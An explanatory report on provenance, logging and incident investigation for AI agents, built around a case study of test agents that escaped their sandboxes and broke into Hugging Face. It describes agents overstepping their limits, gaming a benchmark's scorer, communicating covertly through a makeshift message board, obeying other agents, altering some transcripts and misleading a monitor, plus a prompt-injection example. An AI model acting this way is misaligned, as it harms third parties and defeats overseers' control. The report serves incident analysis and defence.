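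| Purchasing agent | acted on behalf of | Purchasing manager (agent) |

An investigator can follow the graph from the price list back through the database query and the script to the supplier's page, and from there to the supplier. The time in the first row matters because the supplier may edit the page later. PROV would treat the edited page as a different entity, so a web address alone does not identify what the agent read.

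The relation "was derived from" is the hardest to establish. The harness can automatically record that model call 7 used the page and produced the script, but the call also used the system prompt and every other input, so this record doesn't show which of them influenced the script. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas, so the picture isn't derived from that paint even though the painter used it. PROV requires some influence for a derivation but doesn't specify how to detect it. For the purchasing agent, the evidence could come from matching text or from a replay without the page. The graph should include the basis for each derivation, because otherwise a guess by the logging software would look the same as a tested result.

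The graph can also help show who had authority to instruct the agent. The agent acts on behalf of the purchasing manager, so a path of delegation connects it to the manager but not to the supplier. If the script derives from an instruction on the supplier's page, the investigator has grounds to suspect compromise. A missing link is weaker evidence, though, because the company may have forgotten to record that the supplier was allowed to update a product list.

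### PROV-AGENT and the limits of a graph

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents. It makes the AI agent a subtype of PROV's agent and adds types for tool executions, model calls, prompts and responses. Each model call links to its prompt, its response and the model's details, such as its provider and temperature (which controls how random the output is). Each tool execution links to the model calls that informed it. Programmers add one line of code to each tool, and the software records the tool's inputs and outputs every time it runs.

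The demonstration concerned metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. As the printer builds a part layer by layer, a physics model predicts the results of several control settings, and an AI agent chooses a setting. Each choice influences the next, so one mistake can spread through thousands of layers. Souza and colleagues describe five queries over the graph. One traces a faulty choice back to the prompt and sensor data behind it, and another follows the choice forward to the layers it affected. The purchasing company could use the forward query to find every report that contained a wrong price.

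This evaluation shows that the graph can represent such questions, but not that it helps investigators find causes faster or more accurately. Souza and colleagues give no figures for the overhead of recording. They ran the queries on a workflow that imitated the real one, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

The initial implementation stores only the AI agent's name and identifier, although the provenance model supports version histories. A query could therefore find the purchasing agent's decision without showing that someone had changed its tools the day before. The graph also treats the prompt as one entity. If the harness combines the system prompt, the notes and five web pages, a query for the prompt returns them all as a single text. The company would have to record each part separately to connect the script with one supplier's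 page.

### Recording intentions and conclusions

*PROV-AGENT* records the agent's reasoning only as part of the model's response. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes separate fields for it. At each step, the agent writes down its intention, what it concluded from the result and how that conclusion affects its plan. If the plan changes, the new version points to the step that prompted the change. A separate file contains the model and prompt versions, the person or team that delegated the task, and identifiers for the documents that entered the agent's context. It omits documents that the agent could have looked up but didn't.

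Vispute and Kadam give the example of an agent investigating a database that users can't reach. The agent checks the listener, the program that accepts connections, and finds it down on one of three machines. It then revises its plan and discovers that the machine ran out of memory. They argue that nobody could reliably recover the reason for the first check from the tool calls alone. One run might check the listener because it comes next on a list, and another because an error code points to it, but the calls would be identical. The model's text may mention the reason, but different models will phrase it differently, which makes a search across thousands of runs unreliable.

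Putting an agent's reasoning in separate fields makes it easier to search but no more truthful. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that an agent may invent a tidy explanation afterwards or fill the fields with empty phrases. This is a serious concern, because models in Anthropic's experiments with hints often left out the hint that had changed their answer. Requiring the fields also changes the prompt, which could affect behaviour, so a company that wants to use them should measure its baseline with the fields already in place.

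Vispute and Kadam check an agent's account of its actions by recording those actions separately in three places. One program sits between the agent and its tools and logs every request and reply. Another logs each command before the command line runs it, and a third watches for changes to files. The agent can read these logs but can't edit them. Software then compares the logs with the agent's own record and calculates a score from 0 to 1. In one type of error from their deployment, an agent reported searching the Montreal region but had sent a request for Ashburn.

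Such a comparison can reveal a false account of what the agent did, but not of why it did it. It can also miss actions inside a program. If the purchasing agent ran a script, the command log would contain the script's name but not necessarily the query the script sent. Vispute and Kadam plan to test the approach on real investigations, including expert review of the stated intentions. Until they publish results, the support for it is mainly the argument and a preliminary deployment.

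### Common names for telemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports its operations. It records each operation as a span, which has a start, an end and a set of named details. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* uses one span for each call to a model that produces a response or requests a tool. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds operations on agents. If the purchasing agent's model, tools and database connection all follow these conventions, an investigator can put their records on one timeline without translating between formats.

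The conventions are still changing, and in May 2026 they had the status "Development". Greptime (2026), a database company, lists additions in five successive versions, including tool definitions, document retrieval and a span for whole workflows. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, recommends adopting the conventions but keeping track of the version. One reason is that field names can change. The field for the model's provider was renamed from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search that uses only the new name could miss every record from before the change.

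Telemetry also records what an agent did, but not who had the authority to direct it. For example, a span may show that the agent retrieved a supplier's page at 06:02 and ran a script at 06:04. That order is consistent with the page having led to the script but doesn't prove it, and the company would still have to add to the record whether the supplier had any right to direct the agent.

### From records to responsibility

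Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want records that support decisions about who is responsible for harm. They argue that such records must allow people to measure each party's contribution, trace it through the run and intervene before the harm is irreversible. They define the causal contribution of a party *p* to a harmful event *ω* in a run *τ* as

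κ(*p*, *ω*, *τ*) = P(*ω* | *τ*) − P(*ω* | *τ* without *p*'s relevant decisions)

This has the same form as the effect of an input in a counterfactual replay. The company also needs a list of who developed, supplied or maintains each component.

Suppose the purchasing agent's direct query caused damage. In the earlier replays, the supplier's page raised the rate of direct queries from 9 to 62 per cent, so the formula gives the supplier a contribution of 0.53. If the harness vendor had installed a filter for commands on web pages, the rate would have been 15 per cent, so the vendor's contribution is 0.47. The two contributions add up to more than 0.62 because each party could have prevented many of the same queries.

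Hu and colleagues make a party's responsibility proportional to this contribution, but only for harm that the party should have foreseen. If both parties should have foreseen the damage, their shares would be in the ratio 53 to 47. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions such as regulators and standards bodies. The formula doesn't determine how much that should be, so someone has to judge it. The supplier and the vendor could together bear all of the responsibility, or half of it, and still satisfy the ratio.

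Hu and colleagues' experiment tests the narrower claim that monitors trained on records of agents at work can estimate from the first part of a run whether it is about to fail. On four benchmarks, covering tasks such as web navigation and customer service, the monitors did better than chance. One monitor for web navigation sorted partial runs into recognisable situations. In one situation, the agent had chosen a poor search query. Runs in that situation had a failure risk of 0.51, and it typically occurred a quarter of the way through a run.

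A warning at that point could give someone time to stop the agent. But the monitor learns which patterns tend to come before a failure, and it doesn't measure κ because it doesn't remove a party's decision and run the task again. Hu and colleagues link the poor search query to the developer of the search skill, who had not specified its limits. That interpretation is plausible, but the monitor's score would be the same if the user had given unclear instructions.

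### Recording what shaped an agent after release

An agent that learns from feedback can change while its weights and system prompt stay the same. *Cognitive Behavioral Provenance and Integrity (CBPI) for Autonomous AI Agents* (Reilly, July 2026) proposes recording every reward or penalty the agent receives, including ratings, successful tool calls and saved memories. Each record would state the situation, the agent's behaviour, the consequence and who supplied it. If the purchasing manager praised several reports with unusually fresh prices, these records could explain why the agent began to favour the database.

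The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. It expires in January 2027 and should be cited only as work in progress. Its requirement to record ordinary feedback in such detail would be hard to meet, because almost any tool result can affect what an agent does next.

### Protecting the records

Records are useful as evidence only if investigators can tell whether anyone has changed them. The altered transcripts in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 are a reason not to leave an agent in control of its own log.

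A hash chain makes later changes detectable. For each record *r*ᵢ, the logging software calculates

*h*ᵢ = H( *r*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁ )

where H is a cryptographic hash function and ‖ joins the new record to the previous hash. If someone edits record 400 in a log of 1,000, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate all 601 hashes and make the chain consistent again. The company can detect this if it regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside, such as an auditor, because the new final hash will differ from the auditor's copy.

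A digital signature is made with a private key that only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the exact content. Oswal and Cadeddu combine signatures with a hash chain and let customers verify exported records with a separate tool. They admit that an operator with access to both the database and the signing key could rewrite past records and sign them again. A customer with an earlier export could prove the change but not prevent it.

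Model signing applies the same method to a model. The developer signs the hashes of the model's files, and the company checks them before loading the weights. This protects against someone replacing a file in transit. It doesn't verify how the developer trained the model, so a poisoned model with a valid signature would pass.

The system that receives an action can also keep a record of it. In the purchasing agent's case, the database server can log each query under an account that the agent can't use. If the agent's trace contains twelve queries and the server's log contains fourteen, two are missing from the trace, even if the trace has a valid signature.

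| Method | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered the records covered by a hash that the checker obtained independently | That the original entries were true or that every event has an entry |
| Digital signature | Someone with access to the private key signed this exact content | That the content is true or that only the rightful owner used the key |
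| Model signing | The files match those that the developer signed | That the model has no backdoor or that a remote provider is running it |
| Log kept by the receiving system | A request arrived at a certain time with a certain login | What led the agent to send it, or which agent sent it if several share a login |

Records can be authentic but incomplete. Reilly notes that a hash chain alone can't prove completeness, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap. If someone deletes the last 50 of 1,000 records, the remaining 950 still form a valid chain. Oswal and Cadeddu found and fixed a related fault in their own software. They require an exported set of records to count as incomplete unless the software can establish that nothing is missing.

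Even a complete and authentic record may not explain an action. The purchasing company might prove that the model received a supplier's page and then wrote the query. But that evidence would fit an agent that obeyed an instruction on the page, one that copied a harmless example or one that ignored the page and followed its notes. The investigator still has to run tests to tell which explanation is right, but a reliable record ensures that the tests start from the real sequence of events.

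### What to keep, and for how long

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers, the organisations that put an agent into use, store by default the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component. These include reasoning, tool results and safety filter outputs, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers. For each new version, they should log any changes to the training data, feedback, learning methods and harness.

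Under the proposal, developers should also keep records of how the agent gained access to a tool, the errors it encountered and the tool's state before, during and after use. For a shopping agent, the state might be the contents of the basket. Ordinary logs can lack such details. If an agent works through a browser, for example, screenshots may not show that the user had agreed to share data in an earlier session.

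Ezell and colleagues would include redacted logs, the exact version and non-sensitive settings in an incident report, and have developers give investigators the full records on request. For serious incidents, developers should also offer secure access to the model and harness, perhaps on their own premises.

They do not set a retention period. They cite as an example Anthropic's 2025 practice of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its policies. They suggest a similar approach, with longer periods for agents that handle money, use personal accounts or read material about weapons.

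A short default retention period causes trouble when a change is slow. If the purchasing agent's direct queries increased over 32 weeks, a 30-day log would cover only the last four or five Mondays. By the time anyone noticed, the first misleading note and the page it came from would be gone. A company could keep the version history, the hashes, the notes file's revisions and the weekly counts for several years, and the full text for a shorter time. If a supplier later produced an old copy of its page, the company could check it against the stored hash.

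### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. These include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to each match and the people who checked the result.

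Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is about 26 weeks, so it would not cover all of a 32-week change either. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require most systems to store reasoning, refused attempts or the hash of each component. A company could meet the legal minimum and still be unable to tell drift from compromise.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. An agent that compares suppliers' prices would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants generally would.

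The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. In 2025, the third draft of the accompanying code of practice called for root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues observed that year that the EU had not yet described how to do this or what information to use.

### Volume, cost, privacy and trade secrets

The volume of data depends heavily on how a company stores it. Suppose the purchasing agent calls its model ten times in a run, and each call adds 20 kilobytes to the context. Saving the full context at every call takes 20 + 40 + … + 200 = 1,100 kilobytes. Saving each new piece once, with a list of the pieces in each call, takes slightly more than 200 kilobytes. At 10,000 runs a day, the first method produces 11 gigabytes of data daily and the second about 2.

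Vispute and Kadam expect a similar saving. In a comparison they call preliminary, they estimate that an invented ten-step investigation would need 560 kilobytes for repeated snapshots of the agent's state, but 25 to 130 kilobytes for their own records. But a smaller record may lack something a replay needs, such as the exact order of the text or a passage the harness later summarised.

Checking and recording an action before it happens has other drawbacks. Oswal and Cadeddu's control system delays each request and needs an extra program beside every agent. When the system fails, it blocks all actions, so a technical fault can stop the company's work. Letting the agent continue without records would prevent the stoppage but create a gap that an attacker could exploit. A company might block a payment that it can't record but still let the agent read a public web page.

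Hu and colleagues answer the objection about cost by arguing that lack of trust, not lack of records, holds back the use of agents. They compare agents with self-driving cars, whose acceptance depends on public trust. That argument may give a large company a reason to pay for records, but it doesn't make them cheaper or remove the concern, which Hu and colleagues also mention, that such requirements favour companies with more resources.

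Privacy is a harder objection because the most useful records are often the most sensitive. The purchasing agent's context may contain employees' names, confidential contracts and the login from the configuration file. The log should identify which login the agent used without storing the password. Hashes offer little protection when only a few values are possible. For example, anyone could hash every plausible discount between 1 and 50 per cent and find the one that matches the record.

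Some customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that this can rule out a full investigation and suggest strict conditions for such agreements. A customer could instead keep encrypted logs under its own control. That would prevent the provider's staff from snooping, but it would also create another collection of sensitive data that could be stolen.

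Trade secrecy matters most when the cause may lie in the model or its training. A developer can allow an investigation without publishing its weights or data, either by letting an approved investigator run tests on its premises or by providing an interface with limited access to the model's internal workings. Outsiders would still have to trust the investigator's conclusions. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators who receive confidential evidence may lack the technical knowledge to analyse it, and that developers have little incentive to share unfavourable findings.

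### Finding an incident in the records

Good records can still contain incidents that nobody has found. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents involving its models and missed a set that it found later.

The scale makes such misses likely. If 20 of 141,000 transcripts contained an incident, an automated search that detects 90 per cent of incidents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary transcripts would find 18, along with about 1,410 false alarms. Staff could read every flagged transcript and still miss the two incidents among the nearly 140,000 unflagged ones. If they also read 500 of the unflagged transcripts at random, they would have about a 0.7 per cent chance of finding either incident.

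A second model that reads the same transcripts may repeat the first one's mistakes. One of Anthropic's monitors accepted an agent's claim that its surroundings were simulated, and another monitor could make the same error. Searching for what the agent did is less vulnerable to this problem. For example, a company could use network logs, instead of the agent's description of where it was, to list every connection to a computer outside the permitted range.

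A search can also miss evidence because it didn't cover every transcript. The program that starts the runs should therefore keep its own numbered list of them, so that staff can compare the number of runs with the number of transcripts searched. If the list has 141,300 runs and the search covered 141,000 transcripts, staff should first find the other 300.

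## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. For a week after the attack ended, neither company knew whose agents had carried it out.

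Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the events from April to July, the company's response and the training of the models involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and wrote during the attack and in the days before it. It is by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from advanced AI.

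### From notes in May to the attack in July

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems, but could get software packages from OpenAI's internal store. Many sandboxes shared one login to this store.

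Agents had already misused the store during training. On 12 May, an agent needed a file that its task lacked. It guessed that an agent in another sandbox might have the file and left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, which turned the store into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information on the board. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity around that time.

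| Date | Event | What the companies knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board. On-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package store under heavy agent traffic | Responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in, took the store offline and rebuilt it |
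| 8–9 July | In a new round of tests, agents set up another board and reached the internet | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder and cut off its access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | It did not know which AI model the intruder had used |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer | It wanted to know whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
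| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual account activity at OpenAI | Responders saw no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compared their findings | OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible |

The scan on 27 June was weak evidence that anything was wrong. An agent in a hacking exercise may well scan a network whether or not it is keeping to its task, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The message board was much stronger evidence, because isolated agents should have had no way to communicate. The responders knew about the board on 27 June, but OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders handling incidents did not know that it existed or why it mattered. They treated the break-in as a security fault in the store, closed the route the agents had used and let the tests resume on 7 July.

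A few days later, agents found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They used these and weaknesses in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 production machines. They also gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

### How the companies made the connection

Starting from the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found an account at an outside storage service where the agents had been keeping files. Some of those files contained login details for Hugging Face. When OpenAI passed these on, three things matched:

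- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the logins, because it knew that its intruder had taken them.
- The same outside storage account had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The host name of OpenAI's package store, which identifies the machine on a network, had appeared there too.

The first two matches are not independent, because the logins were among the files in the storage account. The account also belonged to an uninvolved person whose password had leaked, so another intruder could have used it. The host name is separate evidence and points specifically to OpenAI. Suppose the odds that the two companies were investigating the same incident were 1 to 1,000 before they spoke. If the logins and the account together were 200 times as likely with one incident as with two, and the host name was 500 times as likely, the odds would rise to 100 to 1. Counting the account as a separate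 match would make the odds far too high.

Even a certain match would show only that the attack had passed through OpenAI's systems, because an outsider who had taken control of the package store would have left the same host name. Investigators needed the agents' transcripts to find out who or what had directed the attack.

### What METR and Redwood examined

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

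Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 285 transcripts, most chosen because they contained signs of the intrusion. A later check suggested that these covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. Some were already in the first set, so the total was about 1,300. To test how complete this collection was, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for their authors. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and the probable author of another six.

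About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, which may have made the misconduct look milder.

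These weaknesses have less effect on the figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, which come largely from text searches. The figure of 700 attackers and all the findings about motives are less certain, because an AI model had to interpret what each agent was doing.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both can be true if the graders and monitors use different records from the ones the investigators received, or if OpenAI means only that no agent rewrote a stored log afterwards. Wijk and colleagues found no successful case of that either.

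However, a log that nobody has rewritten can still contain an entry that was false from the start. If OpenAI's monitors read the same entries as the investigators, its statement is true only in the narrow sense that nobody changed those entries after they were written. The published accounts don't establish whether the monitors did, because OpenAI does not explain how the two sets of records are related. The alterations cast little doubt on the attack itself, which Hugging Face had detected on its own systems.

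### Whether an outsider directed the agents

The intrusion looked to Hugging Face like the work of an outside attacker with powerful AI tools. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system that carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and seemed to use a harness built for security research. The company supposed that the attacker had either removed the safeguards from a commercial model or used an open one without restrictions. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

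That was a reasonable reading of the evidence Hugging Face had. Its first analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events, and its later reconstruction, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Such records can show where an intruder went and what it took, but they would look much the same whether a criminal had ordered the attack or an agent had begun it while trying to pass a test.

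The transcripts made it very unlikely that an outsider was directing the agents. The agents had started with ExploitGym tasks, and their reasoning was full of plans to get a passing score. Information about how OpenAI scores a test would be of little use to a criminal. All but one of the 100 sampled messages could be traced to OpenAI's agents. With a sample of that size, the true share of untraced messages could be as high as about 5 per cent, but neither investigation reports any sign that an outsider wrote them.

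### A change during training

OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and final outputs of past training and test runs for the origins of the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task. The overall rate of unapproved communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

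Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received full credit. Another agent had to set the time of a post on a test website that offered no way to do so. It obtained administrator rights on the machine and changed the time. Each such success would have strengthened the habit, and other research has linked this kind of reward hacking to wider misbehaviour. OpenAI suspects that the message boards arose differently. Agents had learned in training that working together through an approved tool helped them succeed, and they may have tried to do the same where no such tool existed.

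Rebuilding the package store served as an unplanned experiment. The new store started on 6 July without any of the old messages, yet agents had created another board by 8 July, so notes left over from June can't have prompted them. Training may have given the model a tendency to create boards, or the agents may have met the same obstacle and worked out the same solution again, as the agent with the missing file had done in May.

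Running earlier checkpoints of the model on the same blocked tasks would help to separate these explanations. OpenAI doesn't describe doing this, or retraining the model without the rewarded shortcuts. Its measurements also depend on what agents wrote in their reasoning. If agents became more explicit about probing during training, a search of their reasoning would find more of it even if the true rate had not changed. The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation excluded training, so the outside team could not check this part.

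If OpenAI's account is right, the intrusion was a case of behavioural drift. OpenAI wanted a persistent model that worked well with others, not one that broke into other systems to finish a task. The GPT-4o update of 2025 had a similar history.

### A new capability

The agents found and used several weaknesses in the package store that its developer had not known about. They also organised themselves on a scale that OpenAI had not expected. They agreed on ways to address messages, reserve shared equipment and object to a plan. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart, and others then copied the idea. After one agent impersonated another by mistake, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and 19 agents had published signing keys by the end of 13 July. The system often worked poorly. For example, one agent gave the others about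 40 seconds to object to a risky step and went ahead when nobody replied.

None of this establishes a capability expansion, because neither investigation reports a comparison with an earlier version under strong elicitation. Some of the abilities certainly predated the attack, since agents had reached the internet in May and taken control of the package store in June. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated one of the attacks on Hugging Face, but agents were sharing their methods on the board by then, so this doesn't show that Sol could have devised the attack alone.

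Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached even with much more time, although they did not test this. Some agents ran experiments to gain information for others even though this could ruin their own chances of passing, which a lone agent would have had no reason to do.

Numbers alone could explain other successes. If each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a working login, the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents found one would be

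1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

Once one agent posted its find, all the others had it too. This would make the group more capable even though the model had not changed. To separate the effect of sharing from that of a better model, a tester could give the same model the same tasks and the same total computing time, with and without a way to communicate. Testing an earlier model in both conditions would then show whether the newer one was better at working in a group.

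### Redirection by other agents

The messages on the board spread the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it. Agents also took orders from one another. In a random sample of 30, nine had received work directly or indirectly from a single coordinating agent. Because the senders had no authority to give orders, this was a compromise, like the one in the AI Security Institute's exercise.

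For many agents, though, a message seems to have offered a new means to a goal that they already had. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour recorded the reasons in their transcripts, often several for each agent:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared logins or infrastructure | 66 |
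| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to copy, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents could already produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not switched on such a check. In both accounts the aim was to cheat on the test, so this difference in emphasis hardly affects the diagnosis.

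Misunderstanding the task probably does not explain the attack. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part for that reason. An agent that thought the attack was allowed would have little reason to write this. Yet in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it did.

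The 90 per cent figure does not measure how strongly the messages influenced an average agent, because many agents had found the board while looking for a way around their task and so were more likely than others to join an attack. Replaying the runs without the messages would give a better estimate, but Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model. OpenAI had contained the danger after the incident by shutting the model down and restricting access to its weights.

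### Impossible tasks and the test setup

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, despite many attempts. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Relative to their numbers, unsolved tasks therefore came up about

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as often as the others. The transcripts support the same conclusion, because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents looking for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task.

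A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. But ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which is more than OpenAI's 22 per cent. Both figures could be right if models passed some of the impossible tasks by unintended means. This may have happened, since OpenAI's version of the test did not check how a model had passed.

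Impossible tasks also gave agents more time to misbehave, because the research model rarely gave up. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when they could reason for longer. The agent that left the first note in May had faced a similar obstacle, since its task depended on a file it could not reach.

An impossible task explains why an agent looked for another route, but not why it entered another company's systems. The agent's instructions and harness may be part of the reason. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the system prompt and harness from its coding product, Codex. With these, the tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. OpenAI does not name the model it used. It changed the prompt and harness together, so the result does not show which mattered more.

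### How well the evidence supports each cause

| Possible cause | Strength of the evidence | Most useful missing test |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider directing the agents | Strong evidence against it from the transcripts and the traced messages | A search for the authors of the remaining messages |
| Impossible tasks | Well supported by OpenAI's counts and the independent reading of transcripts | The same test without the 198 tasks |
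| Messages from other agents | Well supported as the way the attack spread, but the size of the effect is unknown | Replays without the messages |
| Change during training | Plausible, but based on OpenAI's own review | Earlier checkpoints on the same tasks, with outside access |
| Lightweight prompt and harness | Based on OpenAI's preliminary experiments | Separate changes to the prompt and the harness |
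| New capability | Likely for the group, not established for the model | Earlier models under strong elicitation, with and without a board |

Two well-supported causes combined in the attack. Impossible tasks led agents to look for other routes, and hundreds of agents joined the attack after one shared its discovery on the board. These causes do not explain why so many agents continued after writing that the attack was outside their task. The most likely explanation for that is a tendency acquired in training, which is also the one explanation that nobody outside OpenAI has been able to examine.

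### Records that would have settled the matter sooner

A separate login for every run would probably have helped most. Because many sandboxes shared a login, a request to the package store did not show which agent sent it. With separate logins, the responders on 27 June could have listed every agent on the message board and read its transcript.

OpenAI also needed one shared record of strange behaviour by its agents. A research team had seen the board in May, and responders found it again in June. If both reports had been in one place, the people who handled the break-in on 5 July could have recognised a pattern that had lasted for weeks.

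If the two companies had exchanged network records, they might have found the connection three days earlier. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July did not include the host name or the outside storage account. If Hugging Face already had both when OpenAI called the next day, OpenAI could have searched its own logs for them. But OpenAI did not yet suspect its agents and called only as a customer that might have lost data.

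OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding work rather than on research tests. It estimates that its present monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate how well the monitor would catch future incidents, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

More precise timestamps would have made the reconstruction faster. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate those from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. With exact timestamps, they could have matched the actions that Hugging Face recovered to individual runs at OpenAI.

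The training explanation may still be testable, because OpenAI moved the research model's checkpoints into restricted storage instead of deleting them. If they include versions from before the rise in probing, OpenAI or an outside team could give those versions the same impossible tasks in a properly isolated environment and see whether they also look for a way out.

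## Deciding what to do with the behaviour

OpenAI concluded on 20 July 2026 that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, but the detailed accounts of why they did it didn't come out until more than five weeks later. A company can't leave a suspect agent running that long while it looks for the cause. It may have to decide within hours whether to stop the agent, based on little more than a log.

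### Containment before diagnosis

Security teams face the same problem with people. In 2025, the security company Exabeam hired a remote worker who turned out to be a North Korean operative using a stolen identity. TechTarget's *How AI caught a malicious North Korean insider at Exabeam* reports that a threat-intelligence feed flagged his username when he first signed in. The response team isolated his laptop from the network, although it thought the feed might have identified the wrong person. If he had been an honest employee, he would have lost some hours of work.

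In May 2026, the US standards agency NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that some warned agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that isolating a single machine may not contain an agent that can reach several tools and connected services. To stop the purchasing agent, the company would have to suspend the Monday job, the database login and the e-mail account. Before doing so, it should copy the notes file, the suppliers' pages and the text of the last model call, because a shutdown could erase data needed for a replay.

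### The threshold for holding an agent

Stopping a harmless agent also has a cost. Let *p* be the probability that an outsider has compromised the agent, *L*_hold the loss from stopping a harmless agent, and *L*_miss the loss from leaving a compromised one running. The expected losses are

holding: (1 − *p*) × *L*_hold
running: *p* × *L*_miss

The company should hold the agent when running it has the higher expected loss, so when *p* × *L*_miss > (1 − *p*) × *L*_hold. Adding *p* × *L*_hold to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two losses gives

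*p* > *L*_hold / (*L*_hold + *L*_miss)

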